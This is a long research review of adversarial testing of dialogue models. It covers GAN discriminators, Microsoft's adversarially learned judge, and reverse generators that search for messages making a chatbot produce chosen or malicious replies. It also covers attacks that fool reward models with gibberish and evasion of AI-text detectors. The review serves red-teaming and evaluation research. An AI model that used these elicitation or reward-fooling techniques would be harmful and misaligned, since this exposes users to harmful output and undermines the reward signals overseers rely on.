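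Dubois and colleagues largely fixed this by training a classifier on text from all 37 of their generation settings. It was at least 95% accurate on every setting. But its accuracy fell to 72% on average when they replaced the human news articles in the test with articles from another source, so it had partly learned features specific to the original articles.

Li and colleagues' judge had less text to classify, because a line of film dialogue is short. Ippolito and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on randomly sampled text rose from about 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% on passages of 192 tokens. A judge of single replies may therefore need far more capacity, or a longer conversation, before a score close to 0.5 is good evidence that the replies resemble human ones.

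### What the human comparison adds

Li and colleagues also asked crowdworkers whether they preferred replies from the adversarially trained system or from a mutual-information system. Three crowdworkers judged each of 200 pairs of replies and could call a tie. Crowdworkers also compared three-turn conversations that each system had generated by replying to its own messages.

| | Adversarial system won | Lost | Tied |
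|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Three-turn conversations | 72% | 10% | 18% |

Margins this wide on 200 items are very unlikely to be chance, so people did prefer the adversarially trained system to a fairly strong alternative. It is harder to say how much the discriminator contributed. The generator also trained on human replies throughout, and Li and colleagues deleted training replies of fewer than five tokens, gave less weight to generic ones and penalised repeated words. They did the same for the ordinary models, but it isn't clear that they did so for the mutual-information system.

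The earlier system, which used hand-written rewards, was also tested against a mutual-information model. *Teaching Machines to Converse* reports that it won 40% and lost 36% of comparisons between single replies, and won 72% and lost 12% of comparisons between whole conversations. In the longer exchanges, it did about as well as the system with the learned reward. Li and colleagues infer that the learned reward is more general, because it improved single replies too. That is plausible, but the tests used different samples, the earlier conversations were five turns long, and nobody compared the two systems directly.

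The human comparison is a weak check on adversarial success. It covers only one pair of systems, which the score and the crowdworkers ranked in the same order. The crowdworkers never saw replies from random sampling, the one case where the score clearly conflicted with the researchers' own reading. The size of the gap also differed between the two measures, with the better system leading by 44 percentage points among human judges but by 0.025 or less in adversarial success.

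The crowdworkers were also told to prefer replies that were more specific and relevant to the conversation, an instruction that appears in the dissertation but not in the paper. Their votes are good evidence about relevance, the quality the automatic judge was worst at measuring. But because they weren't asked which reply a person had written, their votes don't show that the replies had become harder to tell from human ones.

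*DIAL* (2025), a study of adversarially trained dialogue simulators, did ask people that question. For each of four simulators, annotators saw 100 pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, and picked the real one. The researchers also trained a separate discriminator for each simulator and tested it on 400 conversations. The human results varied a good deal between annotators and depended on how well they knew each simulator's quirks, so the researchers used a fixed panel of experienced colleagues. Even then, the annotators' rankings of the four simulators agreed only moderately, at 0.39 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

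## Microsoft's Adversarial Turing Test: repeated rounds of attack and defence

The judge that Li and colleagues built scored incoherent replies above bland ones, although nobody had written those replies to fool it. A generator trained to fool a judge should find such errors much faster. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft Research used such a generator to improve a judge of their own. They wanted it to score a chatbot's replies automatically, without a human reply for comparison. GANs are usually trained to produce a good generator, but here the generator served only to expose the errors of the discriminator, which was the judge the team wanted.

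Trained judges of the time accepted a lot of nonsense. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of good replies, and four judges still passed 69–77% of them, compared with 78–94% of the originals. The researchers also asked people to write irrelevant replies that borrowed words from the conversation. One answer in a chat about push-ups was "Push up the window and look out for a minute". The best judge, trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges, was right 88% of the time when the bad replies were random lines from other conversations, but only 67% of the time on the replies people had written to mislead it.

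### How a round works

Gao and colleagues built their discriminator from GPT-2, with an added layer that outputs one number, h, for a message and a reply. It trained on pairs, each made up of a human reply and a machine reply to the same Reddit message, and learned to minimise

−log [ e^h(human) / (e^h(human) + e^h(machine)) ].

This loss is small when h is much higher for the human reply than for the machine one. Only the difference between the two values of h matters, so the best h is log(p_human(y) / p_machine(y)) plus any constant, which can differ between messages. This h therefore ranks the replies to a message in the same order as D*, the ideal discriminator described earlier. A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−h), turns h into a score between 0 and 1.

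The attacker started as DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot trained on Reddit conversations. It wrote several replies to each message and learned by policy gradient, with each reply's score minus the group's average as the reward. Each round had two phases:

1. **Attack.** The attacker trains until the discriminator's accuracy on validation data falls below a lower threshold, or until the attacker has used a fixed number of training steps.
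2. **Defence.** The discriminator trains on the attacker's replies until its accuracy rises above an upper threshold, or until it reaches its own step limit.

The game ends when accuracy has stayed above the upper threshold for several rounds in a row. In the experiment, accuracy stayed above 0.75 after about 30 rounds. Gao and colleagues deferred the exact settings to their code release. Training models of about 700 million parameters took about 48 hours on one graphics processor.

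The stopping rule shows that an attacker with this starting point and this many training steps can no longer do much damage. An attacker that trains for longer or starts from a different model might still succeed.

### Why the attacker starts again each round

In a standard GAN, the generator starts each round with the weights it had at the end of the last one. Gao and colleagues found that this made it hard for the attacker to recover from what it learned early on. At first, the discriminator had not been trained on badly broken sentences and often classified them as human, so the attacker learned to produce them. The same attacker was then hard to train to write well-formed text. This was probably because it almost never sampled fluent replies by then, so the policy gradient had almost none to reinforce.

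The researchers therefore restored the original DialoGPT parameters before every attack. Each new attacker began with fluent replies and faced a discriminator that had already learned to reject the earlier nonsense.

Their example is a set of replies to the message "Why does anything exist?" In round 5, the attacker's answer began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother" and continued in the same mock-biblical style, with some invented words. By round 40, it began "Man, as an Buddhist, that answer is, in fact, no" and ended with "Edits up", apparently an imitation of the notes Reddit users add when they edit a post.

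The later answer is closer to something a person might post, and Gao and colleagues take this as a good sign, since an ideal discriminator should fail only on replies that resemble human ones. But they give only one example from each stage and no fluency ratings. Even the round-40 answer reads worse than the one they sampled from DialoGPT before attack training, "Seems like a good debate topic," so the training was apparently still making the text worse.

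### Forgetting, and training on all past attacks

The plain GAN also suffered from forgetting, which Ma and colleagues later reduced by reusing old comparisons. In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. In a toy experiment much like the one in Goodfellow's tutorial, their generator eventually returned to the type of output it had started with, and the discriminator had to learn to detect it again.

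Text discriminators can be very narrow even without a long training history. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) trained discriminators on summaries that one model wrote at different temperatures. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable token. The entries below are the average probabilities each discriminator gave that a summary was human-written.

| Discriminator trained on | Human summaries | Machine, temperature 0 | Machine, temperature 1 |
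|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Temperatures 0, 1 and infinity | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The discriminator trained at temperature 1 rated the temperature-0 summaries almost as likely to be human as the real human ones. Mixing the temperatures fixed this but made the discriminator somewhat worse at recognising human text. When the researchers used a version of the generator from one training pass earlier, the 0.23 rose only to 0.31, so a change in sampling harmed the discriminator's performance far more than a small change in the generator. They still replaced 1% of the discriminator's training examples with older samples to guard against forgetting.

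Gao and colleagues went further and trained on replies from every earlier round, as well as replies from the untrained DialoGPT. A defence phase ended early only when accuracy exceeded the upper threshold on each round's replies separately. A single average could have hidden a complete failure on one attack if performance on 20 old ones was good.

Sai and colleagues had found a similar benefit from mixing different kinds of bad reply. When they trained their best judge only on misleading replies written by people, its accuracy on those rose from 67% to 82%, but its accuracy on random replies fell from 88% to 86%. Training on both kinds gave 93% and 89%. Another judge's accuracy on random replies fell from 75% to 60% after the same training on misleading replies alone. Resets and pooled attacks both reappeared in 2025, in systems whose attackers learn from a harm classifier.

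### A second judge for relevance

When the attacker only had to fool the human-versus-machine discriminator, its output showed mode collapse. It found a pattern that scored well for any message, and its replies became very similar across conversations. Training the discriminator on thousands of these near-copies improved it little, and a new attacker could easily find another pattern.

Gao and colleagues added a second, already trained judge, which estimates whether a reply belongs to its message or comes from a random conversation. The final score is the geometric mean of the two judges' scores, √(s_human × s_relevant), so a reply has to do reasonably well on both to score well overall. If an all-purpose reply gets 0.9 for sounding human and 0.04 for relevance, its geometric mean is 0.19, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.47.

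They also varied the attacker's sampling temperature, choosing at random between 0.3, 1, 10 and 100. The two highest settings are extreme. At temperature 100, a token normally 20,000 times as likely as another becomes only about 1.1 times as likely. Unless some other restriction applied, replies at these settings were close to random words. The discriminator would have learned from them to reject gibberish, but probably not much about realistic replies.

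### Four discriminators compared

The researchers compared the full method with three alternatives. The first used only ordinary supervised training on human and DialoGPT replies. The second was a plain GAN that neither reset the attacker nor reused earlier attacks. The third did both but dropped the diversity measures. The researchers tested the discriminators on replies from DialoGPT, the trained attackers, GPT-3 and Parrot. GPT-3 is a much larger OpenAI model whose replies none of the discriminators had trained on, and Parrot is a program that repeats an earlier turn of the conversation.

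| Source of replies | Supervised only | Plain GAN | No diversity measures | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0.977 | 0.816 | 0.550 | 0.967 |
| DialoGPT, most probable token | 0.807 | 0.544 | 0.632 | 0.877 |
| DialoGPT, random sampling | 0.458 | 0.482 | 0.597 | 0.695 |
| Worst trained attacker | 0.518 | 0.410 | 0.350 | 0.853 |
| GPT-3, most probable token | 0.699 | 0.780 | 0.732 | 0.857 |
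| GPT-3, random sampling | 0.460 | 0.589 | 0.546 | 0.626 |

The full method made its largest gain against the worst trained attacker, scoring 0.853 compared with 0.518 for ordinary supervised training. Adversarial training without the safeguards did not reliably improve results. The plain GAN and the version without diversity measures each did worse than the supervised discriminator on three of the six sources, including Parrot, which should be easy to detect. This supports the idea that a discriminator can lose old skills while it learns to resist new attacks.

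The plain GAN lacked both resets and pooled attacks, so the comparison can't show how much each safeguard contributed. Gao and colleagues say that resets worked better in their experience but give no separate figures. They also don't say whether all four discriminators faced the same trained attackers, or how many replies they tested.

Oddly, the full method did better on the trained attacker it handled worst (0.853) than on replies sampled from the untrained DialoGPT (0.695). The sampling temperatures may explain this. If the attackers' test replies were sampled at the same four temperatures, about half were near-gibberish. If the discriminator caught all of those, its accuracy on the rest would have been about 0.71, close to its accuracy on the untrained model's replies. The 0.853 would then overstate how well the discriminator handles plausible replies.

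The GPT-3 results are a better test of unfamiliar replies. The full method beat supervised training by about 16 percentage points with either way of choosing tokens, so some of what it learned carried over. But its score of 0.626 on sampled replies is weak and only slightly above the plain GAN's 0.589, a gap that sampling error alone could produce with 1,000 test replies.

Even the accuracy of 0.626 may overstate how well the discriminator did compared with those in earlier experiments. Gao and colleagues don't define accuracy, but if they measured it on pairs of replies, as in training, the task was easier than judging one reply at a time. In the earlier Monday example, the best possible judge is right 70% of the time on single replies and 72% on pairs, counting ties as half right.

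These results show only that the method made a discriminator more robust to attacks it had trained on or similar ones, for Reddit replies and models available in 2021. Despite the name Turing Test, the study has no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the chatbots that score well. It doesn't test for harmful replies either, although Gao and colleagues warn that the Reddit data may contain offensive language.

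### Later versions of the game

Researchers have since applied the same approach to reward models, which score replies for quality and guide the training of chatbots. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues rewarded an attacker for replies that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. Their target was more specific than that of Gao and colleagues, whose attacker earned the same reward whether it fooled the discriminator with a good reply or a bad one.

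The attacks exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One scored replies highly when they only repeated the prompt, much as Parrot does. Another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the third gave higher scores to text without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed that the attack succeeded in 79–100% of the cases they checked, depending on the model.

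To defend against the attack, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these replies to the training data, labelled as the worse answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the chatbots trained with the reward model worse. The researchers suspect this was because the attacks were too similar. Gao and colleagues had the same problem when they left out the diversity measures.

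In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a top-ranked reward model scored optimised gibberish above GPT-5's answers in at least 97.6% of cases, though it gave random tokens low scores. The judge in the Microsoft experiment probably learned to reject random words because of the high temperatures, but this may give little protection against nonsense that an attacker has optimised.

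Researchers have also adapted adversarial training for detectors of machine-written text. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) updated an attacker and a detector in the same training step instead of in long alternating phases. Across 16 kinds of alteration and attack, the average success rate against their detector was 5.53%, only 0.67 percentage points lower than against the next best defence.

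The benefit of adversarial training may also depend on how much data is available. In *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), an adversarially trained detector was 99.5% accurate after training on 32 examples, compared with 86.1% for an ordinary classifier. With 64 examples, the ordinary classifier reached 99.4%.

### Where detection stands in 2026

Detection now works very well on long texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written a given document. The documents averaged 751 words and included essays, news and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose developer employs one of the researchers, also identified 97% and flagged no human documents. Text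 that a model had written or polished from a person's ideas was harder to detect, and the best model recognised 81% of it on a smaller sample.

Accuracy varies widely with the choice of judge. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 99.2% accuracy, while the older Qwen2-72B performed at chance level.

Conversation is harder. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave judges 557 pairs of chat transcripts, one between two people and the other between a person and an AI. The commercial detector GPTZero told the two apart 89% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6, 76% for GPT-5.5 and 55% for people. GPTZero's accuracy on single transcripts was only 77%, which again suggests that pairs are easier.

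GPTZero and the language models failed on different speakers. When the AI speaker was told to play an introverted student, Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59%, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. But GPTZero scored only 59% on Eliza, a rule-based program from the 1960s that Claude and GPT-5.5 recognised every time. Like the discriminators in the Microsoft experiment, it did poorly on machine text that differed from its training data. The newest AI speaker was GPT-4.5, so the benchmark doesn't show how well these judges would detect current chatbots. The human questioners were also trying to expose the AI, which may have made it easier to detect than in ordinary conversation.

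The closest later match to the Microsoft setting is a study of single-sentence replies on Reddit, X and Bluesky. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, trained a new classifier on the output of each of nine open models, most of them small. When the models were given a basic description of the user to imitate, the classifiers detected their replies at least 85% of the time. Adding examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts made the replies harder to detect, with accuracy falling to 75–85% for the models that imitated people best.

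The researchers then generated 20 replies to each message and kept the one most likely to fool a separate classifier. This usually lowered detection by another 5–10 percentage points, but the chosen replies had less in common with what real users had said. Toxicity was among the most useful clues to whether a person had written a reply, so a discriminator for Reddit may respond to toxicity without penalising it.

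Ready-made detectors of machine-written text can do little better than chance, or worse, on short posts, especially when the generator has trained on human ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), one statistical detector scored 0.767 on social-media posts by GPT-4o and 0.514 on posts by a version fine-tuned to imitate human users. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested 14 ready-made detector set-ups on short posts about disasters, written by people or by a small fine-tuned model, and found AUROCs from 0.402 to 0.517.

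Adapting another detector to disaster posts raised its AUROC to 0.817, but much of the gain came from surface features such as length and punctuation. When the detector compared original human posts with factual machine posts, removing differences in those features cut its AUROC from 0.733 to 0.594. To find the faults in one chatbot's short replies, a tester will probably have to train a discriminator on that chatbot's own output and then check whether it has learned anything beyond formatting.

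## Michigan State's reverse dialogue generator: searching for messages that produce a chosen reply

The Microsoft discriminator judged replies to messages that Reddit users had written, so it could only find failures that those messages triggered. A tester can also choose a reply first, then search for a message that makes the chatbot give it. In *Say What I Want* (2019), Liu, Liu and colleagues, mainly at Michigan State University, trained a "Reverse Dialogue Generator" to write such messages.

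### An earlier search inside the model

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, had asked whether any message could make a well-trained chatbot insult or threaten its user. They trained recurrent models on Ubuntu support chats, recorded telephone calls from the Switchboard collection, and film subtitles. They then searched for messages that would produce any of 1,000 malicious replies, 200 of which they wrote by hand. They made the rest through small changes to these, such as adding "oh" or "well" at the start.

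He and Glass used a white-box attack, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines as one with full access to the model's parameters and gradients, whereas a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. They first built messages from continuous values, pushed towards real words, and found inputs that produced 63.4% of a list of ordinary replies. When they rounded those values to actual words, the rate fell to zero. They then switched to changing one word at a time. For each word, they used the gradient to pick 100 promising replacements, ran the model on each, and kept whichever made the target reply most probable.

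| Training data | Malicious targets that became the model's top output | Malicious targets that got a high average probability, from a fluent message |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 49% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 19–20% |
| Film subtitles | 3–7% | 59–61% |

He and Glass tested the search on 500 replies that the Ubuntu models had actually given. It found a message that produced the reply in 65% of cases with one model and 83% with the other. The search therefore misses some messages that exist, but its failure on all 1,000 malicious targets suggests that messages that trigger them are rare or very hard to find. The film subtitles contain many insults, which probably explains the few successes there.

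The right-hand column is less alarming than it looks. A target reply counted if its average log probability per word was at least as high as the model's average on real replies. For one Ubuntu model, that average corresponds to a probability of about 1/52 per token. At exactly this level, a four-word reply plus its end marker has a probability of (1/52)^5, or about 1 in 380 million, so a user would be very unlikely to receive the chosen insult. Any particular human reply is about as improbable, because so many are possible. A reply could also meet the average with one improbable rude word among common ones. When every word had to reach the threshold, the rates fell to 9–10% for Ubuntu and film subtitles and to zero for Switchboard.

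He and Glass trace one threat in the Ubuntu results to the word "kill", which is common there because users talk about killing computer processes. They argue that training had taught the model only what to say, not what to avoid. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019), they used messages from this search to train models not to give malicious replies.

None of the searches made a model produce a string of random words, but a message that would do so may still exist. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that GPT-style transformers, a newer design, can almost always produce any output from some input, though finding that input may be infeasible.

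### How the reverse generator learns

Liu and colleagues wanted a method that needed only the chatbot's replies. Their target model was a publicly released recurrent network trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. The generator was a second recurrent model, which read the chosen reply and wrote a message. They trained and used it in three stages:

1. **Pre-training.** They sent 160,000 Twitter posts to the chatbot and recorded its replies. They then reversed each pair, so that the generator learned to predict the message from the reply.
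2. **Reinforcement learning.** The generator wrote messages for a chosen reply, the chatbot answered, and a similarity score compared the answer with the chosen reply. A policy gradient made high-scoring messages more likely. Scores below 0.5 counted as zero.
3. **Selection.** For each new target, the generator proposed up to 200 messages by beam search. The program sent them all to the chatbot and kept the one whose answer scored highest.

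Bayes' rule shows why reversed pairs are a good start but not enough:

p(message | reply) ∝ p(reply | message) × p(message).

Pre-training teaches the generator to estimate p(message | reply), which favours messages that people often send. A tester wants the message with the highest p(reply | message), however unusual it is. The reinforcement learning stage shifts the generator towards messages that make the chosen reply more likely.

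The similarity score takes the place of a GAN's discriminator. It relies on word vectors, lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. The program averages the vectors of the words in each reply and takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 when they point the same way. Liu and colleagues took the vectors from a model already trained on Google News and never trained the score. Only the generator learned, so this is not a GAN. Unlike a discriminator's score, the similarity score measures how close an answer is to one chosen sentence, not whether it sounds human.

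### How much the generator improved the match

Liu and colleagues tested the generator using real sentences from Twitter as targets, 200 in each of three length groups. For comparison, they also sent the chatbot the message to which a person had originally replied with the target sentence. The table gives the average similarity between the chatbot's reply and the target.

| Message sent to the chatbot | Targets of 1–3 words | 4–6 words | 7–10 words |
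|---|---|---|---|
| Original human message | 0.439 | 0.518 | 0.566 |
| Pre-trained generator, one try | 0.446 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| After reinforcement learning, one try | 0.486 | 0.560 | 0.588 |
| Best of 50 | 0.599 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| Best of 200 | 0.621 | 0.694 | 0.726 |

With 200 tries, the score rose by 28% over the human message for the longest targets and by 41% for the shortest. Most of the gain came from the extra tries. For targets of 7–10 words, a single message from the fully trained generator improved the score by only 0.022, out of a total gain of 0.160.

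Trying 200 messages is a fair tactic, since a real attacker could do it and the chatbot did give the winning answers. But Liu and colleagues used the same score to pick the winner and to grade it, so answers that the score overrates were more likely to be chosen. If messages produced without special training averaged 0.566, with a standard deviation of 0.06, the best of 200 independent tries would score about 0.73. The paper doesn't report the actual spread. It also doesn't give a best-of-200 result for the generator before reinforcement learning, which would have separated the effect of training from the effect of picking the best of 200. Nor were the winners checked by human raters or by a judge that played no part in training or selection.

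The success rates also depend on a lenient threshold. At 0.5, the generator succeeded on roughly 80–100% of targets, but the original human messages already averaged above 0.5 for targets of four words or longer. In an earlier study of automatic metrics, Liu, Lowe and colleagues used a similar score to compare five reply systems with human replies on Twitter. The systems averaged 0.48–0.60, although none was meant to produce a particular sentence.

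The generator did better on a second list of targets, all replies the chatbot had already given to other messages. Each target therefore had at least one message known to produce it, and many were probably bland replies that are easy to trigger.

The study is evidence that a chatbot's replies can be steered, but it doesn't show that the chatbot could be made to say something harmful, because the targets were ordinary Twitter sentences. Liu and colleagues point out that the search by He and Glass failed to produce the exact target replies. The success rates reported by Liu's team aren't comparable, because they tested a different chatbot and accepted approximate matches to harmless sentences.

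### Why averaged word vectors are a weak judge

Liu and colleagues print five successful examples. In one, the target was "i'm just trying to be a good person", and the chatbot answered "i'm not . i'm just trying to be a better person .", which scored 0.952. The opening denial may be a response to the message, which had told the chatbot to be nervous, but it barely lowered the score. In two of the other examples, including one with the target "i was there", the reply matched the target exactly apart from punctuation.

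Averaging makes a single word count for little. Suppose that every word vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. A sentence of n different words and the same sentence with "not" added then have a similarity of

√(n / (n + 1)),

which is 0.93 for a six-word sentence. Real word vectors partly point in the same direction, so the similarity is usually higher still. Word order makes no difference at all, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" score 1.

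Longer sentences also tend to score higher regardless of meaning. If every pair of different words has a similarity of 0.1, two sentences that share no words score 0.18 when each has two words and 0.47 when each has eight. This could explain part of the rise from 0.439 to 0.566 in the scores of the original human messages.

Liu, Lowe and colleagues found that scores based on averaged word vectors also agreed poorly with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.23 on Twitter. The finding applies only indirectly here, because their raters judged whether a reply suited the conversation, not whether it matched a chosen sentence. The researchers suggest that the score mainly measures whether two replies are on the same topic.

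Newer text embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector, don't reliably solve the problem with negation. Cao (2025) found in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that these embeddings gave a sentence and its negation similarity scores of 0.6 to 1. Even when people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the embeddings placed the first closer to its negation than to the second about 23% of the time. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the same weakness in pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school".

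### The 2020 follow-up

In *Chat as Expected*, Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020) trained a separate generator for each target reply instead of a single reusable one. Each generator started as a language model of Twitter posts. The researchers estimated the reward for each word by sampling ways to complete the message, as in SeqGAN. After each round, they also trained the generator to imitate its best messages so far, because almost none of its random attempts earned a reward at the start.

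Average similarity to real target sentences rose to 0.690, 0.726 and 0.748 for the three length groups. Both papers report identical scores for the original human messages, so the targets were probably the same. The improvement over the earlier generator's best of 200 messages was largest for the shortest targets, at 0.069, and only 0.022 for the longest. With the published settings, a search could send the chatbot up to about 12,500 messages for one target, compared with 200 for the earlier generator after training.

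The researchers added a task with a much clearer test of success, in which the reply only had to contain a chosen word. The reward was the chosen word's probability minus that of the most likely other word, taken at the position in the reply where this difference was largest. It is positive when the chosen word is the most likely word at some position. Calculating the reward requires the chatbot's word probabilities, so this part of the method is not strictly black-box, although the paper presents it that way.

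| Target words | Number of words | Success rate | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 200 | 65% | 12.6 |
| Malicious or obscene | 50 | 30% | 38.7 |

The search for malicious words succeeded less than half as often, even though the researchers allowed it twice as many rounds and twice as many messages per round. This search is the closest either study comes to measuring harm, but it produced only 15 successes. A malicious word is also a poor sign that a reply is harmful. In one published success, the chatbot swore while refusing to eat something. He and Glass had made the same objection to keyword tests, citing their "kill" example.

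### Exact matches and their own loophole

A stricter test can require the chatbot to produce the chosen reply word for word. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used this test on much larger models in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. They also began with reversed pairs of messages and replies, then rewarded the generator for making the chosen reply more probable and kept the best of 25 attempts. The generator made Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, reproduce 98.8% of 574 harmful sentences word for word. The same messages worked only 9–12% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the generator had not trained against.

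An exact match shows that the chatbot produced the target sentence, but the easiest way to get one is to ask the chatbot to repeat it. In some training runs, the generator learned to rely on this trick, a case of mode collapse. Showing that a chatbot will repeat a harmful sentence on request is a much weaker finding than showing that it would come up with one itself. In a test on ordinary web text, training on the reward cut the variety of the generator's messages, measured by entropy, from 0.90 to 0.40. The researchers then ran several rounds of training, penalised messages typical of earlier rounds and pooled the resulting generators. This raised the entropy to 1.43 and also improved the best scores.

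A model trained in reverse can also start from a reply that a chatbot has already given. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict text backwards, one token at a time, using text that the target model had generated. After some further training on pairs of prompts and replies, it can propose several prompts that might have led to that reply. A tester can send each prompt to the chatbot to check whether it produces the reply again. If the reply was harmful, this could reveal other messages that trigger the same failure.

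## Film dialogue and a collapsed question generator: two small recent GAN studies

The searches for a chosen reply used a fixed score in place of a GAN's discriminator. Two studies that appeared in 2025 and 2026 instead trained a generator and a discriminator together. In *Limitation Learning*, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025) trained a small dialogue model on film scripts and used its discriminator to look for bad replies. They posted the paper in August 2025, but with the comment "Paper from 2021", and their code page, *limitation-learning*, describes a course project at New York University in autumn 2020.

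### Imitation with a learned reward

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar used generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, without a reward that measures how well it is doing. The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) to copy what the expert did. A small mistake can put a cloned policy in a situation the expert never faced, where it has nothing to copy and makes a larger mistake.

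GAIL lets the policy act for itself during training. Each round has three steps:

1. The policy acts, and the program records each situation s and action a.
2. A discriminator trains to tell these pairs from the expert's.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning to produce pairs that the discriminator takes for the expert's.

In Ho and Ermon's notation, D is the probability that a pair came from the learner, the reverse of the convention used so far. The discriminator tries to raise the following quantity and the policy tries to lower it:

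E_policy[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH.

H is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its choices are more varied, and λ sets the weight given to entropy. Without the last term, this is the GAN objective applied to pairs of situations and actions.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, none involving language. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid figure, behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert. GAIL did less well in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021), which gave several methods the same tuning budget on four simulated robots. Behavioural cloning beat GAIL on three of them, and the researchers recommend considering non-adversarial methods first.

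### Film replies of five tokens

For dialogue, the situation is a message and the action is the reply. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar's policy was a small recurrent network. Its reward was −log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the policy produced the reply. The reward was about 0.1 when D was 90% and 2.3 when D was 10%.

The training data came from the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus, a collection of conversations between film characters. The researchers limited messages and replies to five tokens, counting punctuation, and kept a vocabulary of 1,929 tokens. The full stop appeared 41,324 times, the question mark 27,176 times, and the most common word, "you", 9,447 times.

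Each conversation ended after one reply, so the policy's reply could not affect the next message. GAIL's advantage over behavioural cloning lies in handling situations that the policy's own actions create, and the one-reply limit removed most of that advantage. The resulting setup was close to the Stanford dialogue GAN, including its five discriminator updates for each generator update.

The published replies are poor. The policy answered "i was just wondering" with "ok what ? she good ?", which earned one of its highest rewards. It answered "turn around!" with three question marks, which earned one of its lowest. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar infer that the discriminator valued replies with words as well as punctuation. In their three comparisons of the policy before and after adversarial training, the later replies are no better. One message was a greeting to a doctor, with a placeholder for the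 time of day. The policy repeated the greeting almost exactly after behavioural cloning alone, but after GAIL it produced "you captain ." and "day!"

### A high score for nonsense

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar then tested the discriminator with random replies. They drew five tokens at random, calculated the reward, and repeated this many times. Most strings did not fool the discriminator, but a few earned high rewards. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar call these replies adversarial and warn that they could cause problems if a deployed system produced them.

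A discriminator with this vocabulary is bound to accept some nonsense, because there are 1,929^5 possible five-token strings, or about 27 quadrillion. Even if it correctly rejected all but one in a million, it would still accept about 27 billion.

Training also does little to determine these scores. If neither people nor the policy ever produce a particular string, the formula for the ideal discriminator gives 0/0, so any score is equally good. A real policy gives every string some tiny probability, but the discriminator will almost certainly never see that particular string in training. As in the Microsoft experiment, a discriminator can misjudge nonsense because it wasn't trained on any.

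Whether a chatbot would ever write the nonsense is a separate question. The study's own examples show the difference:

| Bad reply | Fault in the judge | Fault in the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Random string with a high score | Yes | Unknown |
| "ok what ? she good ?", written by the policy, with a high score | Yes | Yes |
| Three question marks, written by the policy, with a low score | No | Yes |

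The researchers could have filled in the unknown entry by calculating how likely their policy was to write each high-scoring string. They had the policy's word probabilities but don't report this check. He and Glass, by contrast, started with replies that a chatbot should not give and measured how likely the chatbot was to give them.

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar demonstrated faults only in the small policy they trained for the project. Their experiment doesn't support their conclusion that they have shown how to characterise the sensitivity of dialogue models to "producing adverse and harmful replies". They didn't label any replies as harmful, use a toxicity classifier or ask people to rate the output, and they give no failure rate, even for incoherent replies. They had planned to flag toxic replies that received high rewards, but a high score for an insult could simply mean that film characters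 talk that way.

### Scoring other chatbots

On the code page, Zalkikar and Kasmanoff describe a more useful test. They hoped to send messages to publicly available chatbots and score the answers with their discriminator, which would at least have examined real chatbot replies. The paper reports no such test, though it suggests replacing the policy with a large model such as GPT-3.

They planned to do this after training the policy and discriminator "to equilibrium". That would have defeated the purpose, because the discriminator carries no information once the policy matches the expert perfectly (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*).

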